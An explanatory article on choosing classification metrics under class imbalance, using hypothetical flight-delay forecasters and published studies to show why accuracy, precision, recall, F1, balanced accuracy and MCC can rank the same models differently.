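# Choosing classification metrics under class imbalance: why F1, recall, precision and accuracy rank the same models differently

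## What the four metrics count

Classification is the task of assigning each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling an email as spam or not spam, or a tumour as malignant or benign. A classification metric is a number that summarises how closely a model's assignments match the true classes. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are among the most common. All four come from the same small table of counts, but they can rank the same models differently. Large disagreements are common under class imbalance, when one class is much rarer than the other.

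Flight delays are a good example of class imbalance because most flights arrive on time. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) uses a 15-minute tolerance to define a delay, the usual choice in aviation. *FlightSense* (Shelke, Shelke and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention to predict delays for US domestic flights, and 19.12% of the 7.07 million flights in its 2018 data arrived 15 or more minutes late. That share is the prevalence, the proportion of cases that truly belong to the positive class. The positive class is the outcome the metric treats as the one to find, whether or not it is desirable, and in a delay forecast it is usually late flights.

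### From a score to four counts

Most classifiers give each case a score, often an estimated probability, such as a 0.3 chance that a flight will be late. The model then flags every case whose score is at or above a threshold, meaning that it predicts the case to be positive. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a chapter in the manual for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares these two steps to estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, scikit-learn flags a case when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, but according to the manual this default suits few real uses.

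*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes an alternative to a fixed threshold, which is to rank a finite list of cases and flag a fixed number or percentage from the top. The prediction for one flight then depends on the scores of all the others, whereas a fixed threshold treats each flight on its own. Both rules divide the flights into flagged and unflagged.

Suppose an airport tests a model on 1,000 past flights, of which 100 were late and 900 on time. The model flags 120 flights, and 60 of those turn out to be late. The results fill a table of four cells, the confusion matrix:

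| | Flight was late | Flight was on time |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flagged it** | 60 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) |
| **Model did not flag it** | 40 false negatives (FN) | 840 true negatives (TN) |

In each name, "positive" or "negative" refers to the prediction, and "true" or "false" to whether it was correct. A false positive is thus a false alarm, and a false negative is a delay that the model missed. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) puts the predictions in the rows, as here, while scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* puts the true classes in the rows, so anyone copying counts from a published matrix should check the labels first.

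Lipton and colleagues point out that once the number of actual positives is fixed, only two of the four counts can vary independently. This test set contains 100 late flights and 900 others, so TP and FN must add up to 100, and FP and TN must add up to 900. TP and FP therefore determine a forecaster's whole confusion matrix, and any metric computed from that matrix is a function of those two numbers.

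### The definitions

The table gives each metric's formula, the question behind it, and its value for the model that flagged 120 flights.

| Metric | Formula | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | What share of all flights did the model classify correctly? | (60 + 840) / 1,000 = 0.900 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the flagged flights were late? | 60 / 120 = 0.500 |
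| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the late flights did the model flag? | 60 / 100 = 0.600 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | What share of the on-time flights did the model leave unflagged? | 840 / 900 = 0.933 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How good are precision and recall together? | 120 / 220 = 0.545 |
| F-beta | (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN) | The same, if recall matters β times as much as precision? | with β = 2: 300 / 520 = 0.577 |
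| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | How well does the model do on the two classes, counted equally? | (0.600 + 0.933) / 2 = 0.767 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | How strongly do predictions and outcomes go together? | 48,000 / 97,488 = 0.492 |

Precision and recall have the same numerator but different denominators. Christen and colleagues describe both as estimates of conditional probabilities. Recall estimates the chance that the model flags a flight, given that the flight is late, and precision estimates the chance that a flight is late, given that the model flags it. Recall is also called sensitivity, true positive rate and, in meteorology, hit rate. The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), or one minus specificity, which is 0.067 for the example model. Meteorologists also use a "false alarm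 ratio", which is one minus precision, or 0.500 for the same model. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, warns against confusing the false positive rate with the false alarm ratio.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), which can be rearranged into the formula in the table. A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of two numbers than the ordinary average does. A model with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.20 has an ordinary average of 0.50 but an F1 of only 0.32, so high precision alone cannot produce a high F1.

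F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Christen and colleagues trace it to a 1979 book by Van Rijsbergen and say it got its name by mistake, when the people who adopted it for a 1992 evaluation of text-extraction systems confused it with a different function in the book, labelled F. Its origin explains why the formula omits true negatives. A search engine may correctly leave out millions of irrelevant documents, and adding more of them should not improve its score. Christen and colleagues doubt that this reasoning applies to classification in general. For example, it matters to patients without cancer whether a test clears them.

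They also object that F1, unlike precision and recall, does not estimate a probability, and that very different models can have the same F1. In their example, 300 of 1,000 cases are positive. One classifier has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, another has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, and both have an F1 of 0.769. They advise against ever reporting F1 without precision and recall.

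F-beta is a version of F1 that can give more weight to either precision or recall. Setting β to 2 favours recall, and 0.5 favours precision. The result always lies between precision and recall, so β makes little difference when those are close together. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) recommends F2 for cancer diagnosis, where a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. But on the paper's breast cancer data, precision was 0.958 and recall was 0.948, so F2 (0.950) barely differed from F1 (0.953). Recall is more informative there because it shows that the model missed about one malignant case in twenty.

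Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally, whatever their sizes. The scikit-learn manual equivalently describes it as ordinary accuracy with each case weighted by the inverse of its class's prevalence. In the 1,000 flights, one late flight therefore counts as much as nine on-time flights. When the classes are the same size, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between prediction and outcome, each coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the flags are unrelated to the delays. It uses all four counts and stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped.

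### Six forecasters on the same flights

Six hypothetical forecasters, M1 to M6, show how far the metrics can diverge. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Each forecaster predicts which of the same 1,000 flights will be late, and 100 of them are. Each flags more flights than the one before it, from none for M1 to 390 for M6, so they could be six different models or one model at six thresholds. The table of definitions uses M4's values.

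| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0.900 | undefined | 0.00 | **1.000** | 0.000 | 0.500 | undefined |
| M2 | 20 | 5 | 80 | 895 | 0.915 | **0.80** | 0.20 | 0.994 | 0.320 | 0.597 | 0.374 |
| M3 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 880 | **0.920** | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.978 | 0.500 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
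| M4 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 840 | 0.900 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.933 | **0.545** | 0.767 | **0.492** |
| M5 | 75 | 120 | 25 | 780 | 0.855 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.867 | 0.508 | **0.808** | 0.467 |
| M6 | 90 | 300 | 10 | 600 | 0.690 | 0.23 | **0.90** | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.783 | 0.349 |

M3 has the highest accuracy (0.920), M2 the highest precision (0.80), M6 the highest recall (0.90), M4 the highest F1 (0.545) and M5 the highest balanced accuracy (0.808). Each metric ranks a different model first because each sets a different limit on how many more false alarms are acceptable to catch one more delay.

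M4 ranks first on MCC, as it does on F1, though M3 and M5 are close behind. Changing β also changes which model ranks first. M3 has the highest F0.5, at 0.588, and M5 has the highest F2, at 0.630. M1 ranks first on specificity, with a value of exactly 1, because it never raises an alarm.

An airport that chose a model by accuracy would install M3 and miss 60 of every 100 delays. If it chose by recall, it would install M6 and miss only 10, but it would get 300 false alarms.

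### The forecaster that never flags a flight

M1 predicts that every flight will be on time. It is correct for 900 of 1,000 flights, an accuracy of 0.900, but finds no delays. M4 finds 60 delays and has the same accuracy, because its 60 false alarms offset the delays it finds. M5 and M6 find more delays than M4 but have lower accuracy than M1. The accuracy paradox is that when one class is rare, a useless model can have high accuracy, even higher than a useful model's.

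Rewriting accuracy in terms of prevalence shows where the paradox comes from:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 0.1, accuracy is a weighted average of recall, with weight 0.1, and specificity, with weight 0.9. M1's recall of 0 therefore lowers its accuracy by only 0.1. If one flight in a hundred were late, M1's accuracy would be 0.99. A model that never flags anything has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence, and any accuracy reported on imbalanced data needs to appear with that figure for comparison.

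The paradox predates machine learning. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. Over the first three months he claimed 95.6% to 98.6% accuracy, depending on the time and district, according to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page on forecast verification. Stephenson gives the counts: 28 tornadoes correctly forecast, 72 false alarms, 23 tornadoes missed and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, which makes the overall accuracy 96.6%. Also in 1884, a critic named Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

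Gilbert's point discredited accuracy as a measure of Finley's forecasts, but the forecasts still had real skill. Their recall was 0.55 and their precision 0.28, and Stephenson calculates that random forecasts issued equally often would have caught about 2 tornadoes instead of 28.

The same thing happens with flight delays. Shelke and colleagues first trained a model on schedule information alone, such as the airline, route and date. Its accuracy on about 707,000 test flights was 0.687. Because 19.12% of flights were late, never predicting a delay would have scored about 0.809. The model did catch 64% of the late flights, at a precision of 0.334, by flagging more than a third of all flights. This is consistent with its training, which gave each late flight 4.23 times the weight of a punctual one. Their final model added data on the weather and the aircraft's earlier flights that day, and reached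 an accuracy of 0.853 and a recall of 0.715. Its accuracy was only about four percentage points higher than that of never predicting a delay, which badly understates its advantage, since it found most of the late flights and never predicting a delay would find none.

Accuracy and MCC are on different scales, so a gap between them is normal on imbalanced data and doesn't by itself show that accuracy has concealed weak performance on the rare class. Liu and colleagues interpreted the gap that way. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign, and it had an accuracy of 0.903 and an MCC of 0.446. On a credit card default dataset, the figures were 0.815 and 0.385. But M4, which has the best MCC of the six forecasters, also has a large gap, with an accuracy of 0.900 and an MCC of 0.492. Comparing each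 accuracy with that of a model that never flags anyone would be a more direct test.

M1 flags no flights, so its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. In this case, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* returns 0 with a warning unless the user chooses another value, and Christen and colleagues set precision to 0 too, for convenience. F1 is likewise undefined when written as a harmonic mean, but the formula in counts gives 0. MCC also has a denominator of zero, and the usual convention is again to report 0. *M-ArtAgent* (2026) applies this convention to a model that answers "yes" to everything on a benchmark with equal numbers of yes and no cases. That model has an MCC of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%, but an F1 of 66.7%.

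These conventions can affect a ranking. The scikit-learn function also lets the user set undefined precision to 1. With that setting, M1, which flagged no flights, would overtake M2 as the most precise of the six forecasters.

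## Decide which outcome is the positive class

Before choosing a metric for a model that predicts flight delays, an evaluator has to decide how late a flight must be to count as delayed, and whether "late" or "on time" is the positive class. The definition of a delay sets the prevalence of delays, and the choice of positive class determines what precision, recall and F1 measure. Either decision can change which model ranks first.

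### The definition of a delay sets the prevalence

EUROCONTROL (2026), the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, publishes the share of flights in each band of lateness every month. Adding up the bands in its April brief and in EUROCONTROL's January brief gives the prevalence of delayed departures under four definitions:

| A departure counts as delayed if it leaves | January 2026 | April 2026 |
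|---|---|---|
| more than 5 minutes late | 47.9% | 39.0% |
| more than 15 minutes late | 28.5% | 18.4% |
| more than 30 minutes late | 16.7% | 8.5% |
| more than 60 minutes late | 7.5% | 2.8% |

On the same April flights, a model that never predicted a delay would have had an accuracy of 0.816 under the 15-minute definition and 0.972 under the 60-minute one. Its accuracy would also depend on the month, because departures more than an hour late were between two and three times as common in January as in April.

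Small differences in wording also move flights from one class to the other. Shelke and colleagues count a flight that arrives exactly 15 minutes late as delayed, while *Prediction of airport on-time performance* counts it as on time. For an operational tool, the airport study also trained a series of models to estimate the chance that a delay exceeds each threshold from 0 to 60 minutes, in 5-minute steps. An airport with such a tool can choose the cut-off that suits each use instead of committing to one definition, but it still has to evaluate the forecasts separately at each cut-off.

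Prevalence also depends on what counts as one case. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, compare datasets used to test anomaly detectors. In MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products, 72.93% of the test images show a defect, but only 3.33% of the pixels are defective. Defects are therefore the majority class for a system that classifies whole images, but a rare class for one that marks defective pixels.

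### Swapping the positive class

If "on time" becomes the positive class, true positives and true negatives swap, and so do false positives and false negatives. Accuracy doesn't change, because it counts correct predictions for both classes. Balanced accuracy doesn't change either, because it is the mean of the two classes' recalls.

Precision, recall and F1 do change. Recall takes the value that specificity had. Precision becomes the share of flights predicted to be on time that really are, which medicine calls the negative predictive value. F1 becomes 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), in the original counts. For the six forecasters, the two sets of scores are:

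| | Precision, late | Precision, on time | Recall, late | Recall, on time | F1, late | F1, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | undefined | 0.900 | 0.00 | **1.000** | 0.000 | 0.947 |
| M2 | **0.80** | 0.918 | 0.20 | 0.994 | 0.320 | 0.955 |
| M3 | 0.67 | 0.936 | 0.40 | 0.978 | 0.500 | **0.957** |
| M4 | 0.50 | 0.955 | 0.60 | 0.933 | **0.545** | 0.944 |
| M5 | 0.38 | 0.969 | 0.75 | 0.867 | 0.508 | 0.915 |
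| M6 | 0.23 | **0.984** | **0.90** | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.795 |

Swapping the positive class changes which model ranks first on precision, recall and F1. M6 goes from the lowest defined precision to the highest, and M1 goes from the lowest recall to the highest. M4 has the best F1 for late flights, but for on-time flights its F1 is lower than that of M1, which never predicts a delay.

The F1 for on-time flights is also high for every forecaster, because 900 of the 1,000 flights are on time and most of them are easy to get right. *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (Zhou, 2025) reports F1 for each class for a model of US departures in summer 2023, when 22.77% left more than 15 minutes late. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 was 0.919 and precision 0.921 for on-time flights, compared with 0.728 and 0.722 for delayed ones. Accuracy was 0.875 whichever class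 was positive. Quoting the F1 of 0.919 without naming the class would make the model look much better at finding delays than it is. The paper's abstract gives the precision for delayed flights as 89.2%, but in the results that figure is the accuracy at a higher threshold, where precision for delayed flights was 82.2%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider this dependence on the choice of class a defect. They study "judges", classifiers that check language models' responses for faults such as safety violations, and argue that a judge's score should not depend on whether "safe" or "violating" is the positive label. In one of their examples, two judges check 1,000 cases, 200 of them positive. Judge A finds 50 of the positives with 20 false alarms, and judge B finds 40 with none. Judge A has the higher F1 with the original labels (0.370 to 0.333), but judge B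 has the higher F1 when the labels are swapped (0.909 to 0.902).

The objection is strong where the labels are arbitrary, as they may be when a judge is used only to estimate how common a behaviour is, but in delay forecasting they usually aren't. The positive class should be the one whose prediction leads someone to act, whether or not it is the rare one. If staff reassign gates when the model predicts a delay, they need to know how often those predictions are right and how many delays the model misses, so "late" should be positive. If a planner instead schedules tight connections only for flights predicted to be on time, the planner needs to know the precision for "on time".

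### What a forecast with no information scores

When the positive class is common, a model can get a high F1 without learning anything. Suppose a share p of N cases is positive and a model flags all of them. It then has pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives. Its precision is pN / N = p, its recall is 1, and

F1 = 2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p)

Its accuracy is also p, while its balanced accuracy is always 0.5, because it gets every positive case right and every negative case wrong.

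A model that flags cases at random does no better. If it flags a share q of all cases, its precision is still p on average, because a random sample contains the same proportion of positives as the whole. Its recall is q, and its F1 is about 2pq / (p + q). *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text, uses a random baseline that flags cases at the true positive rate in the data (q = p), so precision, recall and F1 all equal p. For a task where 19.23% of the texts were positive, the baseline F1 was 0.1923.

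| Prevalence p | F1, flag everything | F1, flag half at random | F1, flag a share p at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.536 | 0.577 |
| 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.643 | 0.900 |

Flagging everything gives the highest F1 in every row, as it always does among models with no information, so it is the baseline to beat. Beating a random guesser is a weaker test, especially when positives are common. At a prevalence of 0.90, a model with an F1 of 0.80 does much better than a coin flip but much worse than flagging everything.

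*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general baseline based on this idea. The researchers consider every classifier that flags a fixed number of cases at random, from none to all, and use the best expected score as the baseline. For most metrics, the best of these classifiers predicts the same class for all, or almost all, cases. They also ask what an F1 of 0.8 means. Rearranging the formula above gives p = F1 / (2 − F1), which is two thirds when F1 is 0.8. If more than two thirds of the cases are positive, flagging everything would have scored higher than the model.

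The airport study shows how much this check can reveal. One of its models, a logistic regression built to explain late arrivals, had an F1 of 0.83 for on-time flights. But 70.5% of the 31,228 test arrivals were on time, so predicting "on time" for all of them would also have scored 0.83. The model found only 2% of the late flights. The study's forecasting models, which use only information available in advance, did better, but none of them was clearly ahead of both baselines. These are the results for 14,905 arrivals, of which 33.7% were late:

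| | F1, late | F1, on time |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the positive class for every flight | 0.504 | 0.797 |
| Random forest | **0.58** | 0.76 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.49 | **0.81** |
| Logistic regression | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The random forest beats the baseline only when late flights are the positive class. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, beats the baseline only when on-time flights are the positive class, and only slightly.

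A score below the baseline of Van de Bijl and colleagues, which they call a major warning sign, may reflect a problem with the metric rather than the model. With "on time" as the positive class, labelling all 1,000 flights "on time" gives an F1 of 0.947, and M4, M5 and M6 all score less. All three do find delays, and their F1 for late flights is at least twice the baseline of 0.182, but finding delays does little to raise F1 for on-time flights.

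### Random predictions at different class ratios

Hermary and colleagues measured the same effect by simulation. They generated random predictions for datasets with class ratios from 99 positives per negative to 99 negatives per positive, repeated each setting 100 times, and computed F1, MCC, AUROC and AUPR. They rescaled MCC to run from 0 to 1, so a model with no skill should score 0.5. AUROC and AUPR are the areas under the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve, and summarise performance over all thresholds.

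With equal classes, random predictions averaged about 0.5 on all four metrics. Their average F1 rose to about 0.70 as positives became more common and fell below 0.1 when only 5% of cases were positive. The F1 formula for flagging half the cases at random gives similar values, 0.66 at 99% positive and 0.09 at 5%. AUPR followed the share of positives almost exactly, so random predictions could reach 0.90 on a dataset where 90% of the cases are anomalies. AUROC and the rescaled MCC stayed near 0.5 at every ratio.

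A single result can be unreliable even when the average is stable. AUROC varied more between runs than the other metrics, and one lucky set of random predictions could reach an AUROC of about 0.75. F1 and MCC typically varied by less than 0.05.

These differences matter because class ratios vary widely across anomaly detection benchmarks. Anomalies make up 0.19% of the observations in UCR, a collection of time series, and 90% of the images in a common test built from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. That test treats one category as normal and the other nine as anomalous. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.947 on the CIFAR-10 test and 0.004 on UCR, so an F1 of 0.5 would be poor on CIFAR-10 but impressive on UCR.

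Hermary and colleagues recommend keeping F1 and reading each score against the class ratio, rather than switching to a metric that ignores the ratio. They say researchers in anomaly detection generally avoid class-balanced metrics because these don't reflect the class proportions found in use. Collot and colleagues prefer metrics that ignore the class ratio for their judges, because the labelled data used to test a judge rarely has the same proportions as the data it will grade.

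### When delays are the majority

Delays can be the most common outcome. *SynDelay* (Xu, Long and Brintrup, 2025) presents a dataset of 155,488 deliveries produced by a generative model trained on real retail records. Of these, 89,709 were delayed (57.7%), 36,724 were on time (23.6%) and 29,055 were early (18.7%). The task is to predict whether each delivery is early, on time or delayed.

They tested five simple approaches, using 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Two ignore the data. One of these guesses among the three classes with equal probability, and the other, ZeroRule, always predicts "delayed". The other three are ensembles of decision trees (a random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost). They used common settings and did not specially prepare the variables, so the results are starting points rather than the best these methods can do. The table gives averages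 over ten runs, with each approach's rank in brackets.

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | F1, delayed | Precision, delayed | Recall, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.3374 (5) | 0.3184 (3) | 0.3572 (5) | 0.4219 (5) | 0.5819 (4) | 0.3310 (5) |
| Always "delayed" | **0.5770 (1)** | 0.2439 (5) | 0.4222 (4) | **0.7317 (1)** | 0.5770 (5) | **1.0000 (1)** |
| Random forest | 0.5724 (4) | **0.4833 (1)** | **0.5601 (1)** | 0.6697 (4) | **0.8830 (1)** | 0.5394 (4) |
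| XGBoost | 0.5754 (2) | 0.4126 (2) | 0.5295 (2) | 0.7123 (3) | 0.6413 (2) | 0.8011 (3) |
| CatBoost | 0.5749 (3) | 0.3096 (4) | 0.4601 (3) | 0.7238 (2) | 0.5837 (3) | 0.9528 (2) |

Always predicting "delayed" ranks first on accuracy, recall and F1 for delayed deliveries, and last on precision and macro F1. Its F1 of 0.7317 equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of deliveries that are delayed. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The rule scores zero on the other two classes, so its macro F1 is a third of 0.7317.

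Xu and colleagues write that the ensembles "substantially outperform trivial baselines", but all three are clearly ahead only on weighted F1. On accuracy, F1 for delayed deliveries and recall, none of them beats the constant prediction. The accuracy gaps are at most 0.005, about the size of the variation between runs, so the ensembles cannot be distinguished on accuracy from a rule that ignores the data. On macro F1, the random forest is 0.165 ahead of the better trivial baseline and XGBoost is 0.094 ahead, but CatBoost is slightly behind random guessing. On precision, the random forest leads by 0.301, XGBoost by 0.059 and CatBoost by a negligible 0.002.

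The share of deliveries that a model labels as delayed equals its recall times the prevalence, divided by its precision. Using the averages in the table, that share is about 94% for CatBoost, 72% for XGBoost and 35% for the random forest. CatBoost had learned something close to the constant rule, which explains its high recall and low macro F1. The random forest correctly labelled about 62% of the early and on-time deliveries, compared with 6% for CatBoost, but it missed almost half of the delayed ones. As a result, the two models had similar accuracy.

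The ranking also depends on how the event is defined. A customer may care only whether a delivery is delayed, in which case early and on-time deliveries form a single class and confusing them is not an error. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy on this two-class question is about 0.69 for the random forest, 0.63 for XGBoost and 0.58 for CatBoost, while always predicting "delayed" still scores 0.577. The random forest was the least accurate of the ensembles on three classes but is the most accurate on two, with the same predictions. The claim of a substantial improvement is therefore fair for the random forest if the aim is to tell delayed deliveries from the rest, but CatBoost barely improves on always predicting "delayed" under either definition.

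### Macro, micro and weighted averages

With three classes there is no single positive class, so evaluators usually treat each class as positive in turn and then combine the results. They do the same with two classes when they want to avoid choosing between them. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

- A macro average is the plain mean of the class scores. Each class counts equally, so a case in a rare class has more influence than a case in a common one.
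- A weighted average weights each class score by the number of cases truly in that class, so the largest class dominates.
- A micro average first adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all classes, and then applies the formula once to the totals. Each case counts equally, which again favours the largest class.

When every case has exactly one true label and one predicted label, micro F1 equals accuracy. Each correct prediction adds one true positive, and each mistake adds one false positive for the predicted class and one false negative for the true class. If C predictions are correct and E are wrong, micro precision and micro recall are therefore both C / (C + E), which is the accuracy. Micro F1 is their harmonic mean, so it has the same value. The equality can fail when cases can have several labels, because the model can miss a label without adding a wrong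 one.

For the six forecasters, with "late" and "on time" each taken as positive in turn, the averages are:

| | Micro F1 (accuracy) | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Macro recall (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.900 | 0.853 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| M2 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.637 | 0.597 |
| M3 | **0.920** | **0.911** | 0.728 | 0.689 |
| M4 | 0.900 | 0.904 | **0.745** | 0.767 |
| M5 | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.712 | **0.808** |
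| M6 | 0.690 | 0.752 | 0.581 | 0.783 |

Weighted F1 ranks M3 first, as accuracy does, because on-time flights get 90% of the weight. Macro F1 gives late flights half the weight and ranks M4 first. Unlike macro recall, macro F1 still depends on prevalence, because each class's precision depends on how common the class is.

Papers use the name "micro F1" for different metrics. Micro F1 equals accuracy when it is computed over all classes and each example has one label. Xu and colleagues use "Micro F1" for their weighted F1, on which the constant prediction scores 0.4222, although its accuracy is 0.5770. Collot and colleagues use "micro average F1" for the ordinary F1 of a two-class problem, which for M4 would be 0.545 rather than 0.900.

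Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that "macro F1" has two meanings. Most people average the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table, but some average the precisions and the recalls first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. M2 scores 0.637 by the first method and 0.705 by the second, and for other models the gap can be as large as 0.5. In one research competition, a team tuned its system for one version and learned later that the organisers had used the other.

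Opitz also criticizes weighted F1 because it can rise when a model makes another mistake. Suppose a model predicts a delay for all 1,000 flights, of which 100 are late. Its weighted F1 is 0.0182. If the test set gains one more late flight and the model predicts that it will be on time, the score rises to 0.0183 because late flights now carry slightly more weight. The increase is tiny here, but an extra mistake can never raise accuracy, and Opitz sees no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

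His main complaint is that researchers seldom explain their choice of metric. He read 42 papers from the preceding five years that described classification tasks at SemEval, an annual language-processing competition. Of these, 73.8% gave no argument for their metric or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard", and only 23.8% gave a formula. Many of the others cited imbalanced classes as the reason for a macro metric, without saying what problem the imbalance caused or how the metric would solve it. The survey covers only one competition series, so it can't show how common the habit is elsewhere.

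The choice of metric can decide which system wins. In a 2017 SemEval task, 37 teams classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the organisers ranked them by macro recall. Two systems tied for first place with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had 66.9%, but it had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall was also similar for all three classes, between 64.0% and 69.8%, while one winner's ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%. Opitz suggests that organisers report complementary metrics, such as accuracy and macro recall, and accept more than one winner when they have no strong argument for a single metric.

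A stated reason for choosing a metric does not justify the choice if it supports a different metric. The airport study says that identifying delayed flights matters most, yet it favours weighted averages, which give more weight to on-time flights. Among its models for explaining late departures, gradient boosting had the highest weighted F1, at 0.73 compared with 0.72 for the random forest. The random forest had a higher macro F1 (0.68 to 0.65) and a higher F1 for late flights (0.56 to 0.47). It found roughly 2,600 more of the 10,270 late departures than gradient boosting did, and raised roughly 3,900 more false alarms.

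## Why two models change places when the metric changes

In the airport study, the random forest flagged roughly 6,500 more departures than gradient boosting, and about 40% of those additional flags were correct. This percentage is the marginal precision, which is the number of additional true positives divided by the number of additional cases flagged when one model flags more than another. On each metric, the model that flags more cases scores higher if the marginal precision is above that metric's cutoff and lower if it is below. Two models therefore change places when their marginal precision lies between the cutoffs of two metrics.

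Marginal precision uses net counts, so it can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when two models flag quite different flights. If one model flags everything the other does and more, as when an airport lowers the threshold of a single model, marginal precision is the precision on the extra flights it flags.

### Deriving the rule

A test set has P positive and N negative cases. Model B flags F cases, of which TP are true positives. Model A flags k more cases than B and has t more true positives, so it has k − t more false positives. The marginal precision is m = t / k.

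| Metric | A scores higher than B if | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | (TP + t) / P > TP / P | m > 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | t / P > (k − t) / N | m > P / (P + N), the prevalence |
| F1 | 2(TP + t) / (F + k + P) > 2TP / (F + P) | m > TP / (F + P), half of B's F1 |
| Accuracy | t > k − t | m > 1/2 |
| Precision | (TP + t) / (F + k) > TP / F | m > TP / F, B's precision |

A gets t more positives right and k − t more negatives wrong, so its accuracy is higher if more than half of the k additional flags are correct. Its recall is higher by t / P and its specificity is lower by (k − t) / N, so its balanced accuracy is higher if t / P > (k − t) / N. This simplifies to t / k > P / (P + N), which means the fraction of additional flags that are correct must exceed the fraction of all cases that are positive.

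In the F1 row, the denominator 2TP + FP + FN equals the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases, or F + P. Cross-multiplying and cancelling the common term leaves t(F + P) > k × TP. The same steps without P give the condition for precision, which applies only if B flags at least one case.

F-beta has the denominator F + β²P, so A has the higher F-beta if m exceeds TP / (F + β²P), which is B's F-beta divided by 1 + β². This cutoff equals B's precision when β is 0 and falls towards 0, the cutoff for recall, as β grows.

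Lipton and colleagues proved the F1 condition for a single model that can flag one more group of cases. Half of an F1 score, TP / (F + P), never exceeds either 1/2 or the precision, TP / F. So if the model that flags more has higher accuracy or higher precision, it also has higher F1. It often has higher F1 without having either, which is why F1 tends to favour models that flag more than the most accurate one.

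A cutoff can also be expressed as a number of false alarms per true positive, since a marginal precision of m means (1 − m) / m additional false alarms for each additional true positive. The break-even number is one for accuracy and nine for balanced accuracy when 10% of flights are late. For F1, it depends on model B's F1. Net benefit, a metric from medical decision-making, follows the same rule with a cutoff that the user chooses.

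### When the metrics have to agree

If A finds more of the positives than B and raises fewer false alarms, A scores higher on all five metrics. When A also flags more cases in total, t is larger than k, so m is above 1 and above every cutoff. When A flags fewer, B is the model with additional flags but has fewer true positives, so m is negative and below every cutoff.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through an example classifier with 80 true positives and 90 false positives on 100 positive and 900 negative cases, the same mix as the 1,000 flights. M5, one of the six forecasters, has 75 true positives and 120 false positives. M5 flags 25 more cases than the example classifier but finds 5 fewer positives, a marginal precision of −0.2, so none of these metrics could rank M5 higher. Compared with M1, which never flags anything, the example classifier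 has a marginal precision of 80 / 170, or 0.47. This is just under the cutoff for accuracy, so its accuracy is lower than M1's (0.890 against 0.900), but its balanced accuracy is higher (0.850 against 0.500).

The metrics must also agree when both models flag the same number of cases. The marginal precision is then undefined, because k is 0, but with F fixed every metric depends on the number of true positives alone:

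- Recall is TP / P and precision is TP / F.
- F1 is 2TP / (F + P).
- Accuracy is (2TP + N − F) / (P + N).
- Balanced accuracy is half of TP / P + 1 − (F − TP) / N.

All five metrics rise with TP. M4 flags 120 flights and finds 60 delays. A model that flagged 120 flights and found 66 delays would have higher accuracy (0.912 instead of 0.900), precision (0.55 instead of 0.50), F1 (0.60 instead of 0.545), recall and balanced accuracy.

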